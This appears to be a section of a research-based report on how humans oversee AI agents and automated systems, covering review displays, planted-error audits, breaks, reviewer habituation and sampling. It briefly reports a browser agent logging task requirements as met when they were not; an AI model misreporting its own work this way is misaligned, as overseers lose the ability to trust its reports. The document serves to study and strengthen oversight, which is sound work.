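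Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to do this for an agent that uses a web browser. People using the standard display, a long log of steps and screenshots, missed small but important errors. When participants asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the log.

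Twelve people each judged eight finished results, four with each display. They were right on 37 of 48 results with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, a negligible difference in a study of this size. Correctly rejecting a wrong result took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Its green check marks may have contributed, because they appeared whenever the agent had logged a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

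An overseer's display also affects what she thinks her job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun, though errors in those answers aren't necessarily the ones that matter most.

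The participants then designed their own displays. They grouped similar answers and put borderline fails in a separate area, so that an overseer could look first for students who had failed because of an AI error. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button on individual answers because it encouraged people to decide every case again. The researchers combined these ideas with a theory of job design to produce twelve considerations for designers. Some conflict. For example, a friendly, human-like assistant may make the work more pleasant but may also make the overseer more biased towards the AI. Nobody measured whether the new designs help people catch more errors.

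### Planted errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also decided more quickly that nothing was there when targets were rare. Airport screeners face this problem because hardly any passengers carry bombs.

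Many airports respond by using software to insert a false threat, such as a gun, knife or bomb, into the X-ray images of roughly 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, she learns at once that the threat was false and inspects the bag's image again without it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the software records how many they detect.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a T among L-like shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained one, and gave feedback on these, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising noticeably more false alarms. In a later experiment students looked for both T and O, and the benefit was greater for whichever letter the researchers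 planted more often. A bank that plants only forged payslips may therefore make its staff better at finding forged payslips but not much better at finding other problems.

Becker and colleagues list earlier experiments that tested other plausible remedies in this kind of search. Researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which areas they hadn't looked at, or split the display into two parts, but none of these got rid of the problem. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

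Planted threats can also be used to measure screeners' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to carry through security. About 100 planted threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance.

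Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula gives the number of planted threats this requires:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the present reliability, k is how many times longer the test becomes, and R is the new reliability. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 170 planted threats, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At this airport 2.9% of images contained a planted threat, so a screener would have to inspect more than 13,000 bags to see 390. An overseer who reviews 20 loan applications a day would need about three years to see that many planted errors at the same rate. For slow work like hers, a separate test with more errors makes more sense.

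Planting errors has drawbacks. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the planted images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. An organisation must also remove any planted error that overseers miss before it affects a patient or applicant.

The alertness that comes from seeing an error may not last long. In the experiment with the coding agent, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a defect that caused a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups were very small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the result suggests an occasional reminder won't be enough. Participants also saw their results halfway through the session, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Since everyone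 saw their results, this improvement could have come from feedback or practice.

### Keeping old skills and teaching new ones

Handing a task back to people for a while can restore their attention. In a 1996 experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated task in a flight simulation. Participants who took over the task for ten minutes partway through later detected more automation failures than those whose task had stayed automated. This is good evidence for a short spell of manual work during a shift, but it doesn't show how much practice preserves a skill over several years.

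In the simple skill model above, a person's long-run skill equals the share of the work she does by hand. Suppose a system does 90% of an overseer's work, and her employer switches it off for one working day in ten. She then does 19% of the work by hand instead of 10%, so her long-run skill rises only from 0.1 to 0.19. If the model is roughly right, an occasional day without AI won't preserve much skill.

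But the model counts all practice as equally useful, and an hour of difficult cases with feedback probably teaches more than an hour of routine ones. The main advantage of simulators is that they can present several serious faults in one session. They probably work best if the faults vary, because practising the same few may not have prepared the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study for unfamiliar instrument failures. An office could build a cheap equivalent from its own difficult past cases.

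General training about AI isn't enough alone, as the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training showed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers what errors to expect and how to recognise when their own attention is fading. The second skill may be hard to teach, because people were confident even when they had missed a defect.

Junior staff are a harder problem because they used to learn from the routine work that systems now do. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, describe a prototype called SHIELD that tries to restore some of this learning for programmers:

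1. The coding agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
2. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a record of what the programmer already knows.
3. If it finds a likely gap, it adds a question to a queue, which the programmer can answer whenever she likes.
4. If her answer shows that the gap is real, it gives her a short lesson and later checks what she learned.

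In one example, an agent changes a program so that it waits longer after each failed attempt to send a message. SHIELD then prompts the programmer to explain the main idea behind the change.

The researchers, who work at the consultancy Accenture, have not yet tested SHIELD on users. A junior with a deadline might never open the queue. Explaining why correct code works is also a different skill from finding out why faulty code fails, and overseers need both. An employer could have juniors do some tasks unaided before seeing the agent's version, and plant faults in other versions for them to find. This would take up time that the agent was supposed to save, so managers would have to treat it as training instead of slow production.

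### Workload, breaks and permission to override

Research on baggage screening gives fairly direct support to breaks and rotation. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes, and their performance fell faster as the shift went on. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. That interval might be harmful for someone who needs ten minutes to understand a piece of code, so employers should set it by measuring when their staff's performance drops.

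A cap on caseload should also depend on how long careful work takes. In the coding experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Someone with six hours a day for reviewing could handle about 33 tasks at the slower pace and 62 at the faster one. The slower figure includes time spent fixing the defects, so it overstates the time needed to find them. Still, a manager who expects 60 such reviews a day shouldn't assume they will be careful. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as part of the work and leave time for it.

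Managers could also watch for changes in how often reviewers approve work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that repeat reviewers approved more of the code written by AI agents over time, with increases of 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 3.8 for Devin. The reviewers might have become complacent, or the agents might have improved. People who reviewed several agents showed similar increases for each, which suggests that the reviewers had changed, but there were too few of them to be sure. A rising approval rate is therefore a reason to test reviewers with known errors, but not enough to blame them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people are judged by it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the window open to make their reviews look longer.

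There is much less evidence for rules that protect overseers who override a system. The case for these rules comes mostly from places without them, such as the Polish job centres where some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing output targets that discourage checking, and not letting people oversee outputs if they benefit from the approval. Employers could also let overseers override first and explain later, so that they don't have to complete a form while the next case waits. Someone should still check the overrides of overseers who are protected from punishment, because many of those overrides may be wrong.

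### Which remedies have been tried with AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues collected about two dozen remedies from research on automation and adapted them to AI agents, but didn't test any. Many of the remedies have been tried only with older systems.

| Remedy | Tried with AI agents? | Tried elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, or choosing when to see the answer | No known trial | Yes, with AI advice on meals and diagnoses |
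| Displays that direct attention | Yes, with 12 people: faster, but not clearly more accurate | Yes |
| Approval before important actions, limits on what the agent may do, review in batches | In use, but no known trial of whether people catch more errors | Yes, approval of automated actions |
| Automated checks before human review | In use; one study counted who caught which errors | Yes |
| Tracking review times and approval rates | Observed, but not as a way to improve oversight | Partly |
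| Planted errors | Used to measure oversight; no trial against a comparison group | Yes, with baggage screeners and students |
| Tracking whether the overseer asks for more information when stakes rise, or whether the agent's style changes as she tires | No; both are new proposals | No |
| Regular practice without AI | No known trial | Partly, in flight simulations |
| Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | No known trial | Yes, breaks and rotation |
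| Separate roles and better incentives | No known trial | Little direct evidence |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't require tired overseers to notice that they are tired. This is an advantage because Dissanayake and colleagues found no reliable warning sign in participants' heart rate, breathing or eye movements, so a smartwatch probably couldn't alert them either.

### An audit with planted errors

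Suppose an employer adds 40 known errors to 1,960 outputs that experts have confirmed are correct. An overseer reviews all 2,000 cases as she normally would. She catches 26 of the errors, or 65%, and wrongly overrides 59 of the correct outputs, or 3%. With only 40 errors, her true detection rate could be from about 50% to 80%.

Despite these seemingly good results, she would increase the number of errors if she reviewed 10,000 real cases of which 1% were wrong. She would remove 65 of the 100 errors but add about 297 by overriding correct outputs, bringing the total to about 332.

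Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each kind of error costs. In the notation of the earlier checking rule, and leaving aside the cost of her time, her review does more good than harm if

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × W

where p, d and L are the error rate, her detection rate and the loss from an uncaught error, f is the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, and W is the loss from a wrong override. The table assumes that d stays at 65% and f at 3%.

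| System's error rate | Errors removed in 10,000 cases | Errors added | An uncaught error must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 325 | 285 | 0.9 times as much as a wrong override |
| 1% | 65 | 297 | 4.6 times as much |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 300 | 46 times as much |

When a system errs in 1% of cases, a human overseer is well worth having if an uncaught error means a missed brain bleed and a wrong override only leads to a second scan. The overseer does more harm than good if the task is sorting job applications and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. As the system improves, the overseer has fewer errors to correct but just as many chances to introduce one.

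A second reader could remove much of this harm by reviewing only the overrides, which make up fewer than 4% of the cases. The overseer overrides 362 outputs, 65 rightly and 297 wrongly. If the second reader upholds 90% of the right overrides and reverses 80% of the wrong ones, about 59 of each remain. For the two reviews together to break even, an uncaught error now has to do only about as much harm as a wrong override, not counting the reviewers' time.

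The audit probably overstates how well the overseer catches errors. Errors made up 2% of the test but only 1% of her normal work, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. She may also have recognised some of the planted errors if they looked artificial. However, if nobody had confirmed that the other 1,960 outputs were correct, about 20 of them would have been wrong at the usual error rate. She might have caught 13 of these, and the auditor would have counted those correct flags as mistakes.

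A test with 40 planted errors is also too small to rank individual staff, but combining the results of five overseers is enough to estimate their department's detection rate. If they catch 130 of the 200 errors, that rate is probably between 58% and 72%.

### When to stop reviewing every case

If an uncaught error is only twice as bad as a wrong override, the organisation in this example would do better to stop reviewing each case. It could instead review a random sample, monitor results in aggregate, or rely more on automated checks, all of which still require skilled people.

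A fairly small random sample can show whether a system is working. If reviewers who make no mistakes find no errors in 300 random cases, the error rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would find none only about 5% of the time. But if 10,000 cases contain 100 errors, a sample of 300 will include only about three of them, and the other 97 will still take effect. Sampling is therefore best for decisions that the organisation can correct later without much harm. It is a bad safeguard against rare disasters, because if one case in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it.

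Real reviewers make mistakes, and this can badly distort the result. Suppose that the overseer from the audit reviews a random sample of real cases. She flags 65% of the 1% that are wrong and 3% of the 99% that are right, or 3.6% of the sample in all. A manager who took her word for it would think the system was more than three times as bad as it is. If the manager knows her rates from the audit, he can correct for them:

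estimated error rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

This gives (0.0362 − 0.03) / (0.65 − 0.03) = 0.01, the correct rate of 1%. But a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the audit had put f at 3.5% instead of 3%, the estimate would be 0.2%. It would be better to have several of the most skilled people read each sampled case independently and then discuss any disagreements.

Aggregate monitoring can reveal patterns that no single case shows, but the people doing it need to understand statistics as well as the work. A fall in overrides, for instance, could mean that the system has improved or that overseers have become less attentive. They also need information about outcomes that the system prevents them from seeing. For example, an employer would have to interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to learn how many good ones its software turns away.

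Automated checks are most useful for faults that a machine can test for. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who caught the errors when one person and a team of AI agents ran three scientific experiments. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents often found faults by inspecting code and logs, while the person often noticed results that made no scientific sense. Removing the person would therefore have removed a different kind of check, as well as reducing the number of errors caught. The percentages exclude any errors that nobody noticed.

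A passed check can make people less careful about what it didn't cover. Participants in the coding experiment missed most of the hidden defects even though they knew that the checks were incomplete. An organisation can limit the damage by making actions reversible. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents save checkpoints so that developers can undo changes instead of catching every problem beforehand. Someone still has to notice the problem, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

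The EU's legal restrictions on solely automated decisions may also apply if nobody reviews each decision. In many cases the organisation would still need staff who can reconsider a decision when someone contests it.

Those staff and the people who review samples all need to be good at the work. If two experts replace ten ordinary reviewers, the experts may see enough difficult cases to stay in practice, but nobody is learning to take over from them. Their employer could have juniors decide the sampled cases unaided, then compare the juniors' answers with the experts' and the system's. The experts have to read these cases anyway, so most of the extra time would be the juniors'.
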